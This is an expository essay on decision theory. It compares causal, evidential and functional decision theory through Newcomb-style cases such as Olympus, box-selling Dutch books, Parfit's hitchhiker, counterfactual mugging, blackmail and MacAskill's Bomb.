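Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that some version of CDT might recommend the coin, so they add a case in which the act that earns the most is causally dominated. Carl can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping Death is worth $1,000, as before. If he dies on Olympus, he talks to the gods afterwards, which he values at $1,501. Dying there is therefore worth $500 ($1,501 − $1,001), and surviving there is worth −$1 ($1,000 − $1,001).

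| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

In every column, both cities pay more than Olympus. Carl therefore rules out the climb, whatever probabilities he assigns. He goes to one of the cities, where Death meets him, and gets $0. Fiona considers only the cells in which she and Death are in the same place. Those pay $0 in either city and $500 on Olympus, so she climbs. Eve climbs too.

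Every standard version of CDT rejects Olympus, whatever it recommends at an equilibrium. The only exception Levinstein and Soares know of is Spohn's one-boxing theory. They think the case is a more general counterexample to CDT than the coin, and that its correct answer is clearer than that of Newcomb's problem.

A two-boxer can reply that Olympus is Newcomb's problem in another setting. With Aleppo left out, staying in Damascus is better than climbing Olympus whatever Death expects. If Death expects Carl to stay, staying pays $0 and climbing −$1. If Death expects him to climb, staying pays $1,000 and climbing $500. An agent whom Death expects to climb has better options, just like an agent whom Newcomb's predictor expects to take one box. Anyone who accepted the dominance argument in Newcomb's problem has the same reason to accept it here. When Carl dies in Damascus, he will wish he had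 gone to Aleppo, but he won't wish he had climbed Olympus, because that would have left him $1 worse off.

### Selling boxes to Carl

In all these cases, a causal theorist can say that Death put Carl in a terrible position and that no decision theory is to blame. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) give a case where this defence is unavailable because Carl could walk away without losing anything.

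A seller offers two boxes at $1 each. Carl may buy one of them or neither, but not both. Yesterday she forecast what he would do and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. Her forecasts are right 75% of the time, and Carl has no way of randomising that she can't predict. The boxes then contain:

| Seller's forecast | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Carl buys box 1 | $0 | $3 |
| Carl buys box 2 | $3 | $0 |
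| Carl buys neither | $3 | $3 |

Whichever box Carl buys, it has a 25% chance of containing $3. He pays $1 and gets back 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average, so he loses an average of $0.25.

According to CDT, Carl should buy a box anyway. Let p₁ and p₂ be his credences that the seller predicted he would buy box 1 and box 2, respectively. Each box is full unless she predicted he would buy it, so the chance of being full is 1 − p₁ for box 1 and 1 − p₂ for box 2. Since p₁ and p₂ cannot add up to more than 1, at least one of them is 0.5 or less. That box has at least an even chance of holding $3, so its expected value is at least $1.50 and his expected profit from buying it is at least $0.50. Buying nothing is worth $0, so Carl buys a box.

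Carl buys a box even though he can foresee regretting it and, one might object, should therefore refuse. *How does this allow extracting money from CDTheorists?*, an online discussion of the argument, explains why. The $0.75 is the value of a box conditional on his taking it, and CDT does not use conditional values. His estimate drops to $0.75 once he has paid, because he has then learned which box he took, but the regret he foresaw does not enter his calculation when he decides to buy.

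Eve and Fiona buy nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer think Carl's loss is worse for CDT than Newcomb's problem, where he wins less than Eve but still wins something. Newcomb's problem is also so unlikely to arise that a causal theorist might dismiss it, whereas anyone who can predict Carl has a financial motive to offer him these boxes.

The seller doesn't need to be very accurate either. Suppose she is right 55% of the time about which box Carl will buy, and puts $2.10 instead of $3 in any box she expects him to leave. Carl will value one of the boxes at $1.05 or more, but whichever he buys will be worth 0.45 × $2.10 = $0.945 on average. People are often at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds against people.

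### A certain loss on Monday

Carl might get lucky with a box, so Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the case to make his loss certain. The seller makes her forecast on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells Carl that she won't offer them if he pays her $0.20.

On Monday, Carl treats his choice on Tuesday like any other future event. He knows he will buy a box, and that whichever he buys will probably be empty, so he expects to lose $0.25. Losing $0.20 is better, so he pays. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers, but on Monday he has no way to bind himself to refuse on Tuesday. A series of choices that guarantees a loss is called a *Dutch book*.

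The problem is Carl's choice on Tuesday, not his reasoning on Monday. If Eve knew that she would turn into a causal theorist overnight, she would pay the $0.20 as well. In a Dutch book, the bookmaker is usually assumed to know no more than the victim, but here the seller has her forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore suggest having a third person make the forecast and fill the boxes, so that the seller knows no more about them than Carl does.

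A causal theorist may object that an agent's advice to herself can reasonably change over time. In Newcomb's problem, Carl would commit to one box in advance but takes both on the day. EDT also has conflicts between earlier and later choices, and Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a series of choices in which evidential agents predictably do worse than causal agents. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that in Newcomb's problem the forecast is made between the two points of view. Nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday. The seller has already filled the boxes, and Carl changes his mind only because a future choice has become his present one. They agree that philosophers need to study further what sequences of choices show, but the original offer involves only one choice.

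### Repairing CDT

As with Ahmed's coin, a causal theorist may reply that Carl could randomise. If he picked a box by a coin toss that the seller couldn't predict, he would make money on average. But CDT never gives him a positive reason to toss the coin. He considers it only when the two boxes look equally good, and an extra cent in one could break the tie. The seller can also watch for a coin and empty both boxes if she sees one. Tossing it would then cause Carl a loss, so he goes back to choosing a box in a way she can predict.

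If Carl's choice must be ratifiable, he has no permissible option. If he supposes that he will buy box 1, box 2 looks better, and vice versa. If he supposes that he will buy neither, he should expect both to be full, so buying one looks better.

Carl could also follow whatever plan he would have committed himself to before his first choice. He would then refuse to pay on Monday, since planning to buy nothing is certain to cost $0.20 less than planning to pay. This removes the Dutch book but not the loss in the one-choice offer. It also makes his choices depend on irrelevant details. In an example from Oesterheld and Conitzer, he decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, Newcomb's predictor studies him on Friday, and he faces the boxes on Saturday. He should take one box because his first choice came before the predictor studied him, but he would take both if he had not had the peppermint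 decision to make.

Another repair makes Carl averse to risk. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, applies this to The Frustrater, Spencer and Wells's case with two boxes and a $40 envelope. Solomon uses a theory of Lara Buchak's that gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome, for example by squaring it, so that 50% counts as 25%. Suppose Carl has a credence of 0.5 that the predictor expected him to take the envelope, and 0.25 for each box. He then has a 75% chance of finding at least $50 in box A and a 25% chance of finding $100. Box A is worth 0.75² × $50 + 0.25² × $50 = $31.25 to him. Box B is worth the same, so he takes the $40 envelope.

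This works only for some credences, as Solomon acknowledges. As Carl becomes more confident that the predictor expected him to take the envelope, the boxes look safer. Similarly, if Carl were sure he would refuse the seller's offer, he would expect to find $3 in either box. Risk aversion doesn't help with Ahmed's coin at all. If Carl thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, tossing the coin is exactly as risky as choosing a city, and it costs $1 more.

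Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case "a devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT", but they describe one modification that would let Carl refuse the boxes and still take both in Newcomb's problem. He could use a range of probability distributions instead of a single credence for each forecast, and judge each act by the distribution that is worst for it. Box 1 is probably empty on one distribution and box 2 is probably empty on another, so each purchase looks like a loss and he buys nothing. He would have to keep taking both distributions seriously even when he was confident of refusing, which is hard to reconcile with what he knows about the seller's accuracy. If he could do that, the same pessimism would lead him to buy Ahmed's coin, because each city would be worth almost nothing on its worst distribution and the coin would still be worth $499. He would never climb Olympus,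 since each city would be worth more than the mountain on every distribution.

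## Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent boxes: where CDT and EDT both lose

In the problems so far, CDT and EDT have each lost in cases that the other handles well. Eve, who follows EDT, pays the money the termite letter demands, and Carl, who follows CDT, takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a person could in principle beat both by switching between the two theories at the right moments. Switching doesn't help in Parfit's hitchhiker or the transparent Newcomb problem, because Eve and Carl make the same choice and both end up badly off. In each problem, the agent finds out what the predictor did before she acts.

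### A lift out of the desert

Yudkowsky and Soares adapt the hitchhiker problem from Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons*. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers to take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to him. He cannot make her pay once they arrive, but he can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying. If he leaves her behind, she loses the equivalent of $1,000,000. Once he has brought her to the city, should she pay him?

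Carl refuses to pay. The driver has already rescued him, and paying would only make him $1,000 poorer. Eve also refuses, although she took one box in Newcomb's problem. Her choice in that problem was evidence about what an opaque box contained, but here she already knows that the driver believed her, so paying would only be evidence that she has lost $1,000. Both can foresee in the desert that they will refuse in the city, so neither can honestly promise to pay. The driver sees this and usually leaves them to die.

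Fiona, who follows FDT, pays. The driver's judgement depended on what her decision function returns for an agent who has reached the city. If she supposes that it returns "refuse", she must also suppose that he probably drove away without her.

To compare the average results, suppose the driver's errors run both ways, so that he abandons 1% of the people who would pay and rescues 1% of those who would not:

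- Those who would pay: 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −$10,990
- Those who would not: 0.99 × (−1,000,000) + 0.01 × 0 = −$990,000

The payers do better by $979,010. They would still come out ahead if the driver were right only 51% of the time.

Many people feel sure they would pay, but this is weak evidence for FDT. Carl refuses because he cares only about his life and his money. If breaking a promise bothered him more than losing $1,000, CDT would recommend paying, and the driver would see that he meant his promise. Schwarz notes more generally in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that real people also care about integrity, reputation and doing the right thing. He wonders how much of the case for FDT depends on examples whose agents care about none of these.

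### A full box in plain view

Gary Drescher's transparent Newcomb problem is Newcomb's problem with boxes the agent can see into. Unlike Parfit's hitchhiker, it involves no promise or debt of gratitude. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if he expected her to take only that box on seeing it full. She now sees $1,000 in the first box and $1,000,000 in the second, and must decide whether to take both or leave the $1,000 behind.

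Carl takes both boxes, as he did when one of them was opaque. This time Eve does too. If she sees that the second box is full, she knows that taking both will bring her $1,001,000 and taking only that one will bring her $1,000,000, and her choice gives her no further evidence about the contents. The predictor can foresee their choices, so Carl and Eve usually find the second box empty and leave with $1,000. Fiona takes only the second box, and she usually finds it full.

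Yudkowsky and Soares note that this is the hitchhiker's problem again. A full box corresponds to a rescue, and leaving the $1,000 corresponds to paying the driver. The payoffs also match, once $1,001,000 is added to each outcome in the desert:

| Hitchhiker | Payoff | Transparent boxes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver leaves her | −$1,000,000 | Box empty, takes both | $1,000 |
| Driver rescues her, she pays | −$1,000 | Box full, takes one | $1,000,000 |
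| Driver rescues her, she refuses | $0 | Box full, takes both | $1,001,000 |

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the most common view is that a rational agent takes both boxes, while many people think she should pay the driver. They suggest that the framing explains the difference, because people focus on the money in the box problem but on death in the desert, where refusing to pay also means betraying someone who saved her life. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust. But this also weakens the intuition that she should pay the driver, which many people would otherwise count in FDT's favour.

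When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, few of the students who took one box were evidential theorists. The one-boxers argued that committing to one box makes the predictor likely to fill it, and many came to agree that this reasoning also supports taking one box when both are transparent.

### What Fiona does with an observation

When Carl and Eve see a full box, they rule out every possibility in which it is empty. Fiona keeps those possibilities, because she treats what she sees as an input to her decision function and chooses the function's output for that input.

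Fiona's graph has one node for her decision function's output on seeing a full box and another for its output on seeing an empty one. The forecast depends on the "full" output and determines what is in the box. What she sees then determines which of the two outputs controls her act. When Fiona sees a full box, she intervenes to set the "full" output and recomputes everything downstream of it, *including what she sees*.

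Let q be her credence that she would take both boxes if the second one were empty. Suppose the "full" output is "one box". There is a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw this and filled the box, so that she takes $1,000,000. Otherwise she faces an empty box, and gets $1,000 if she takes both. One-boxing is therefore worth

0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × 1,000 = 990,000 + 10q

Now suppose the "full" output is "both boxes". There is a 1% chance that the predictor made a mistake and filled the box, so that she takes $1,001,000. Otherwise she again faces an empty box. Two-boxing is worth

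0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × 1,000 = 10,010 + 990q

For any q, one-boxing is worth at least $990,000 and two-boxing at most $11,000, so Fiona leaves the $1,000 behind. (Yudkowsky and Soares misprint the $10,010 as "$110,00".)

While looking at a full box, then, Fiona evaluates two-boxing by imagining that she would probably be looking at an empty one. She still believes that the box is full and that she is about to take $1,000,000 from it. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the imagined scenarios as tools for comparing outputs, not as beliefs. Schwarz objects that what she sees should restrict which scenarios matter. The $1,000,000 is in front of her and no choice of hers can remove it, so a scenario in which it is missing should not affect her choice.

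What Fiona should do on seeing an *empty* box depends on exactly what the predictor forecasts. Here he forecasts only her response to a full box, so she can take both and collect $1,000. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses an earlier version by Gibbard and Harper, in which the predictor simply forecasts whether she will take one box. Suppose an agent would take one box if the second were full and both if it were empty. Either forecast about her would then come true, and Meacham assumes that a stingy predictor would leave the box empty. To be sure of a full box from an accurate predictor, she must be willing to take one box even when she can see that it contains nothing. When the predictor errs, she leaves with nothing at all. (A later case replaces the empty box with a bomb.)

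### Binding oneself to an irrational act

Carl and Eve would both like to precommit. Before the driver has judged him, Carl would pay up to $979,010 for a contract that forced him to pay the driver in the city. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. Binding oneself takes foresight and may cost money. The driver cares only about what his passenger will do, so an FDT agent, who would pay in the city anyway, gets the ride without a contract.

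Causal theorists reply that signing the contract influences the forecast and the later act does not. They say the same about a contract to take one box. Parfit thought it could be rational to make oneself act irrationally. In one of his examples, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him irrational for a while, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, even though what he does under its influence is not.

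Schwarz says much the same about the boxes. Someone who binds herself to take one box turns her future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything. So a rational agent may *end up* taking one box, but in his view she can't rationally *decide* to.

This position is consistent, but Carl still does badly whenever he can't bind himself. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne accepted a similar consequence in 2004. They held that rational agents who can't bind themselves are exploited in certain situations, and that their decision theory is not to blame. Meacham calls this the Binding Principle and rejects it. An agent who can bind herself has an extra option, so she faces a different problem. A theory's good advice in that problem doesn't excuse its bad advice in the original one. The excuse would work if no rule could avoid the bad result without binding,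 but Meacham describes rules that can, and FDT is another.

Being able to bind himself wouldn't always help Carl either. If the predictor made his forecast before Carl was born, nothing Carl signs can influence it. So he takes both boxes and usually gets $1,000, as Meacham points out. Binding would help Eve even then, as long as she could do it before seeing what is in the boxes.

An agent who first hears of the boxes while looking into them has had no such chance, unless she had already committed to taking one box in any Newcomb problem. Schwarz doubts that this commitment would pay. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon fills an opaque box only for people who would take *both* boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone who meets this demon takes both boxes, so those who would take one box in the original problem get $1,000 and those who would take both get $1,001,000. Schwarz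 says we can't tell which disposition would earn more without more information about the world.

One commenter on Carl's post replies that vengeful demons are rare, whereas people decide whom to trust by judging character all the time, which is much like Newcomb's problem. That seems right about human society, and it gives people a practical reason to become trustworthy. But Carl denies that keeping one's word is rational when nothing more depends on it, and this doesn't refute him.

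### Paying for a blindfold

Economists commonly hold that a fully rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off, but Eve does. If she puts on a blindfold before she sees the boxes, and the predictor takes this into account, she faces the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where she takes one box and expects $990,000. With her eyes open she expects $11,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold. Carl wouldn't pay anything for it, because he takes both boxes whether or not he can see into them. This argument counts against EDT but not against CDT.

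A defender of Eve can reply that the principle applies only if nobody reacts to what she is going to learn. Negotiators, too, sometimes gain when others can see that they don't know something. But Meacham describes a case from Arntzenius in which information hurts Eve even though it doesn't affect the events she is betting on.

The Yankees and the Red Sox play ten baseball games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. A winning bet gains $1 on the Yankees or $2 on the Red Sox, and a losing bet loses $2 on the Yankees or $1 on the Red Sox. On average, betting on the Yankees gains 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = $0.70 per game, and betting on the Red Sox loses $0.70. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it.

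Whether the predictor tells Eve that she will win or lose, she prefers the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays $2 instead of $1 and a losing bet costs $1 instead of $2. So she bets on them every time and expects to lose $7 over the series. Carl knows that his bets don't affect the games, so he ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees and expects to gain $7. Eve would pay up to $14, the difference between the two results, to avoid hearing the predictions.

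### A theory that recommends itself

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use, and CDT fails this test. If Carl could rewrite his own way of deciding, he would choose to take one box if the predictor studied him after the rewrite, because the rewrite would then influence the forecast, but both boxes if the predictor had studied him earlier. He would therefore not turn himself into Fiona, for whom the timing of the forecast makes no difference. Some causal theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that rational choice can be inconsistent over time. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to reserve the word "rational" for procedures that the best theory of action endorses.

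Meacham states the requirement more exactly, using an idea from Skyrms. A decision rule is *self-recommending* for an agent if, by the rule's own standard, no other way of making all her decisions looks better. Demanding this for every agent would be unreasonable, because someone who expects to forget how a coin landed has good reason not to leave a bet on it to her later self, whatever rule she follows. Meacham therefore considers only agents who expect to learn from evidence normally, keep the same values and keep following the rule.

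Even for these agents, EDT is not self-recommending when the boxes are transparent. CDT fails in a problem without a predictor, which Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne call Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) and offers them to a woman one by one, faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she must leave the Garden of Eden, which is worth −10 to her. No single piece affects whether she takes infinitely many, so she gains by accepting each one, whatever she does with the others. She accepts them all and ends up with −9. A rule that stopped her after 100 pieces would have given her nearly the whole apple and let her stay.

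Self-endorsement alone can't establish much, because a rule that required agents to follow it and rank it above all others would pass the test, however bad its other advice. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the precommitment and information arguments are persuasive because FDT agents achieve greater utility. A causal theorist who doesn't judge theories by their average payoff can therefore resist those arguments too.

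### Choosing a policy

In the transparent Newcomb problem, Fiona set the output for a full box and left her response to an empty one as an unknown, q. She could instead choose both responses at once. A *policy* is a full plan that assigns an act to every observation she might make. With two possible observations and two acts, she has four policies:

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Average result |
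|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | $10,010 |

She picks the policy in the top row, then looks at the boxes and follows that policy. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer this version of FDT, but they mostly use the simpler one because, as far as they can tell, the two differ only in some multi-agent problems.

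To see how they can differ, suppose one copy of Fiona wakes in a red room and another in a blue room, and each wins $10 if the two press different buttons. The policy "left in the red room, right in the blue room" always wins. But a copy who considers only what her function should return for "red" can't tell which button is better until she knows what it returns for "blue".

The best-known argument about policies concerns *counterfactual mugging*, which Vladimir Nesov described on LessWrong in 2009. A predictor who never errs tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000 only if he predicted that she would pay on tails. After the coin lands tails, he tells her all this and asks for the money.

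Carl and Eve refuse. Once they condition on tails, paying costs $100 and brings nothing. Fiona compares the policies from before the toss:

- Pay on tails: 0.5 × 10,000 + 0.5 × (−100) = $4,950
- Refuse on tails: $0

So she pays, because the output she is choosing also determines what the predictor would have done on heads. She still includes that possibility in her calculation after learning that the coin landed tails.

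Paying after tails is harder to accept than paying the driver. The hitchhiker who pays is probably alive because she is someone who pays, whereas the person who pays after tails gets nothing for her $100. Out of 1,000 payers, about 500 collect $10,000 each and the other 500 lose $100 each. An agent who didn't yet know which group she would be in would gladly agree to pay. Defenders of paying think she should still choose as if she didn't know, while their opponents think she should use what she has learned.

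It is also unclear how much knowledge she should set aside. Suppose the predictor replaces the coin with a distant digit of π and counts an odd digit as tails. Before anyone has worked out the digit, paying looks like as good a policy as it did with the coin. But if the digit is odd, it could never have been even, so she never had any chance of getting $10,000. An agent who pays anyway must judge her policy as if she did not yet know a mathematical truth.

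### Other routes to the same behaviour

Philosophers defended paying the driver long before anyone proposed FDT. In the 1980s, David Gauthier argued that we should assess an agent's disposition to choose before assessing her acts. On his view, a disposition is rational if an agent can expect to do at least as well with it as with any other, and an act is rational if it expresses a rational disposition. People disposed to keep their promises get out of the desert, so it is rational for them to pay when they reach the city.

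Justin Fisher, in *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, identifies problems in Gauthier's formulation and develops his own. He argues that his theory better serves the purposes for which people actually use a notion of rationality. He doesn't think intuitions about cases give a strong reason to prefer either his theory or CDT.

An agent could have had a different disposition, so supposing that she did involves no mathematical impossibility. Schwarz asks why Yudkowsky and Soares don't use this kind of supposition. They considered having the agent suppose that she decides by a different function. But the predictor modelled the function she actually has, so she would still have to suppose that this function behaved differently for his forecast to match her choice. A disposition theorist can avoid this problem when the agent's disposition caused the forecast, as in the hitchhiker's case. The approach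 is harder to apply to twins who came to reason the same way independently, because changing one twin's disposition would not cause any change in the other's.

Meacham's cohesive decision theory evaluates complete strategies, which assign an act to every decision problem that the agent could face. Write P₀ for her initial credences, u₀ for her initial utilities and Σ for a sum over all possible worlds w. The value of a strategy S is then

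V(S) = Σ P₀(w | S) × u₀(w)

The agent finds a strategy with the highest value and does what it prescribes for her present problem. According to Meacham, this theory, unlike Gauthier's, doesn't require willpower or a plan made earlier. She pays the driver even if she had never thought about deserts before.

The formula above is the evidential version. A causal version replaces the conditional probability with a causal one. The two versions still disagree in some of the ways Eve and Carl do. An agent using the causal version takes both boxes if the predictor made his forecast before the agent existed. An agent using the evidential version refrains from smoking if her initial credences connect a strategy of smoking with the lesion. FDT is meant to avoid both results, but this requires the agent to suppose something impossible.

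Meacham acknowledges that his theory has counterintuitive consequences, including taking only one transparent box. He also describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but will probably start drinking if she goes there. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so his theory recommends going, even though she doesn't expect to avoid drinking. It is also unclear which credences count as initial. Using the first ones an agent ever had seems arbitrary, so Meacham prefers those the agent ought to have with no evidence at all.

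A more recent proposal gives up the claim that paying the driver is rational. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied uses decision theory to determine which choices are rational, and a separate "commitment theory" to determine when people should bind their future selves to irrational ones. An agent makes one general commitment now, to act from then on in whatever way it would have been good to have committed to. In the city she would like to keep the $1,000, but she pays out of loyalty to her past self. People do this on a small scale when they decide in the evening to get up early, and then do. Schmied claims that someone who makes this commitment will act as FDT recommends, without believing anything strange about controlling the past.

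Causal theorists could accept much of this, since they already think it is often rational to bind oneself. But the commitment gives no guidance to a hitchhiker who first thinks about the matter when she reaches the city. It also gives up the claim Yudkowsky and Soares most want to establish, that the rational act and the profitable disposition go together. Schmied thinks FDT's supporters are closer to the truth, and offers the new framing mainly to make their advice easier to accept.

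The proposal also depends on whether a rational agent can stick to a plan that conflicts with her present preferences, which philosophers call *resolute choice*. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, examines several arguments that she can, including that it may be rational not to reconsider a plan, and that it may be rational to follow a beneficial way of deliberating even when it leads to an act she doesn't prefer. Bermúdez (2010) thinks resolute choice looks compelling only from a perspective that can't guide action. In the desert, being rescued and then paying is clearly the best plan, but the hitchhiker has to carry it out at the cash machine, when only the payment is left.

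## Blackmail and the bomb: accepting a known loss

Fiona, who follows FDT, pays the driver once she is out of the desert, and leaves $1,000 in a transparent box while taking $1,000,000 from the other. These are small sacrifices in situations she is glad to be in. But FDT also requires her to accept terrible losses in situations that arise only because a predictor made a mistake about her. Critics regard these cases as some of the strongest evidence against the theory.

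### A program that only payment can stop

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who has information that incriminates him and the agent. He has written a program that will publish the information online, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them. Once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 from the agent within 24 hours can stop it. The program automatically sends the agent a letter when it starts. The blackmailer doesn't want to incriminate himself, so he runs the program only if he predicts that she would pay on receiving the letter. His predictions are perfect. The agent receives the letter and must decide whether to pay.

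Eve, who follows EDT, and Carl, who follows CDT, both pay. Carl refused when he got the termite letter because his money would have done nothing about the termites, but this time paying stops the program and saves him $999,000. The blackmailer can foresee that both will pay, so he writes to them. Before the blackmailer made his forecast, each would have paid up to $1,000 for a way to commit to refusing.

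Fiona again compares the two outputs. If her function returns "pay" on receiving the letter, the blackmailer writes to her and she loses $1,000. If it returns "refuse", a blackmailer who predicts perfectly never writes and she loses nothing, so she refuses.

A less perfect blackmailer will sometimes write to a refuser. Let e be the probability that he wrongly expects a refuser to pay, and suppose that he never overlooks a payer. The average losses are then:

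- Pay: $1,000
- Refuse: e × $1,000,000

Refusing is better when e is below 0.1%. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, the error rate is 0.09%, so refusing costs $900 on average and Fiona refuses. They add that she would pay if the rate were "0.011%", but refusing would then cost only $110. They must mean 0.11%, at which refusing would cost $1,100.

Fiona refuses when the blackmailer's error rate is below the demand divided by the damage. That threshold is 10% for a demand of $100,000 and one in a million for a demand of $1. So, following FDT, she still pays when the demand is small and the blackmailer is careless about whom he threatens.

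### When the letter comes by mistake

Suppose the error rate is 0.09%, and 10,000 people would pay and 10,000 would refuse. All the payers get letters and lose $10 million in total. Nine of the refusers get letters and lose $9 million in total. Refusers are $100 better off on average, but each of those nine could have stopped the program for $1,000 and loses $1,000,000 instead.

If Fiona is one of the nine, she knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her, and she still refuses. As with the transparent boxes, she evaluates "refuse" by what happens on average to agents whose function returns it, and such agents seldom get letters. Yudkowsky and Soares add that she wouldn't even want to switch to CDT for the duration of the crisis. An agent that switched to CDT whenever a letter arrived would pay, so the blackmailer would write to it.

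Schwarz finds this advice insane. In his version, the agent can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and is certain never to be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone in future. Schwarz thinks the agent should obviously pay. It has already been blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail "isn't on the table", even though someone disposed to refuse would probably not have been blackmailed. He stipulates that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so even an FDT agent could be blackmailed. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

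Schwarz's referee report points out that in most of the scenarios Fiona considers when she evaluates refusing, no letter arrives and she never refuses anything. So she is asking what would happen if FDT recommended refusing, not what would happen if she refused in the ordinary sense. Schwarz thinks Yudkowsky and Soares should state the theory in terms of what FDT recommends throughout.

As with the twin prisoner's dilemma, Schwarz suggests solving the problem by changing the agent's preferences. A proud man who would rather bring the blackmailer down with him than submit will refuse under CDT, so a good predictor won't write to him. For this to work when the demand is $1,000, he must dislike submitting more than losing $999,000. But his pride doesn't adjust to the blackmailer's accuracy, as Fiona's policy does. If the blackmailer wrongly threatened 5% of refusers, the proud man would still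 refuse and lose $50,000 on average, while Fiona would pay the $1,000.

### MacAskill's bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) gives a case in which the loss is terrible and the saving is trivial. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100.

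A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to find out whether she would take the box called Left or the one called Right. He put a bomb in Left if he predicted that she would take Right, and otherwise put nothing in Left. His error rate is one in a trillion trillion. He wrote her a note saying that he predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent has a happy life and is the last person in the universe. She knows that she will never meet anyone again, and that nobody has predicted any of her future choices.

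| | Predictor expected Left | Predictor expected Right |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | Loses nothing | Burns to death |
| Take Right | Loses $100 | Loses $100 |

Carl and Eve know they are in the right-hand column, so they pay the $100. According to MacAskill, Fiona takes Left. If her function returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too, and the predictor would almost certainly have put nothing in the box.

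This reasoning assumes that the simulated agent also saw a bomb, which MacAskill doesn't specify. As one commenter on his post points out, if the simulated agent saw an empty box, the prediction depends only on what Fiona does when Left is empty. FDT then recommends taking Left when it is empty and Right when it contains a bomb, which is the sensible answer.

Schmied removes the ambiguity by having the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left. His version has no simulation, and instead of costing $100, taking Right covers the agent's living room in glitter that takes hours to clean up. This version has the same structure as the transparent Newcomb problem, and Fiona clearly takes Left. The rest of this section assumes that the predictor in MacAskill's version also forecasts her response to seeing the bomb.

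### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill uses the case to show that FDT violates a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*. If a decision-maker is certain of the state of the world and of how much utility each act would bring her, the principle requires her to choose the act that brings the most. Expected utility is a way of dealing with uncertainty, and she has none. In Bomb, the agent is certain that Left means burning to death and that Right means losing $100, so the principle requires her to take Right.

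One might object that a good reasoner is never completely certain of such a fact. MacAskill answers that an agent assigns probability 1 to everything in her evidence, and that a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well for his purpose.

Fiona also violates Guaranteed Payoffs whenever she refuses to pay a blackmailer whose letter has arrived, and when she leaves $1,000 in a transparent box. Several commenters on MacAskill's post note that a hitchhiker who has reached the city violates it by paying the driver. Anyone who thinks it is rational to pay him must therefore reject the principle as MacAskill states it. Bomb shows how much an agent who rejects it may have to give up.

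### How much life must be worth

Fiona's advice depends on how much she values her life. Let V be the loss, in dollars, that would be as bad for her as burning to death. If her function returns "Left" on seeing a bomb, she faces a bomb once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases, so her average loss is V ÷ 10²⁴. If it returns "Right", she loses almost exactly $100. FDT therefore recommends Right only if

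V > 100 × 10²⁴ = 10²⁶

This is a hundred trillion trillion dollars, roughly a trillion times what the world economy produces in a year.

Suppose Fiona sets V at $10 million. Returning "Left" then costs her an average of 10⁻¹⁷ dollars. She would take Right only if the predictor were wrong more than once in 100,000 cases. If she refused to accept even the smallest risk of death to save money, she would always take Right under FDT, but she would also have to refuse to cross a road to save $100.

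One commenter on MacAskill's post suspects that the example exploits a bias about tiny chances of horrible outcomes. Most people would refuse $100 to press a button that had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death. The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. Fiona would then take Left if the predictor's error rate was below about 10%, and on the rare occasions when the predictor was wrong, she would pay $1,000 to avoid paying $100. This choice is much less shocking, but it violates Guaranteed Payoffs in the same way.

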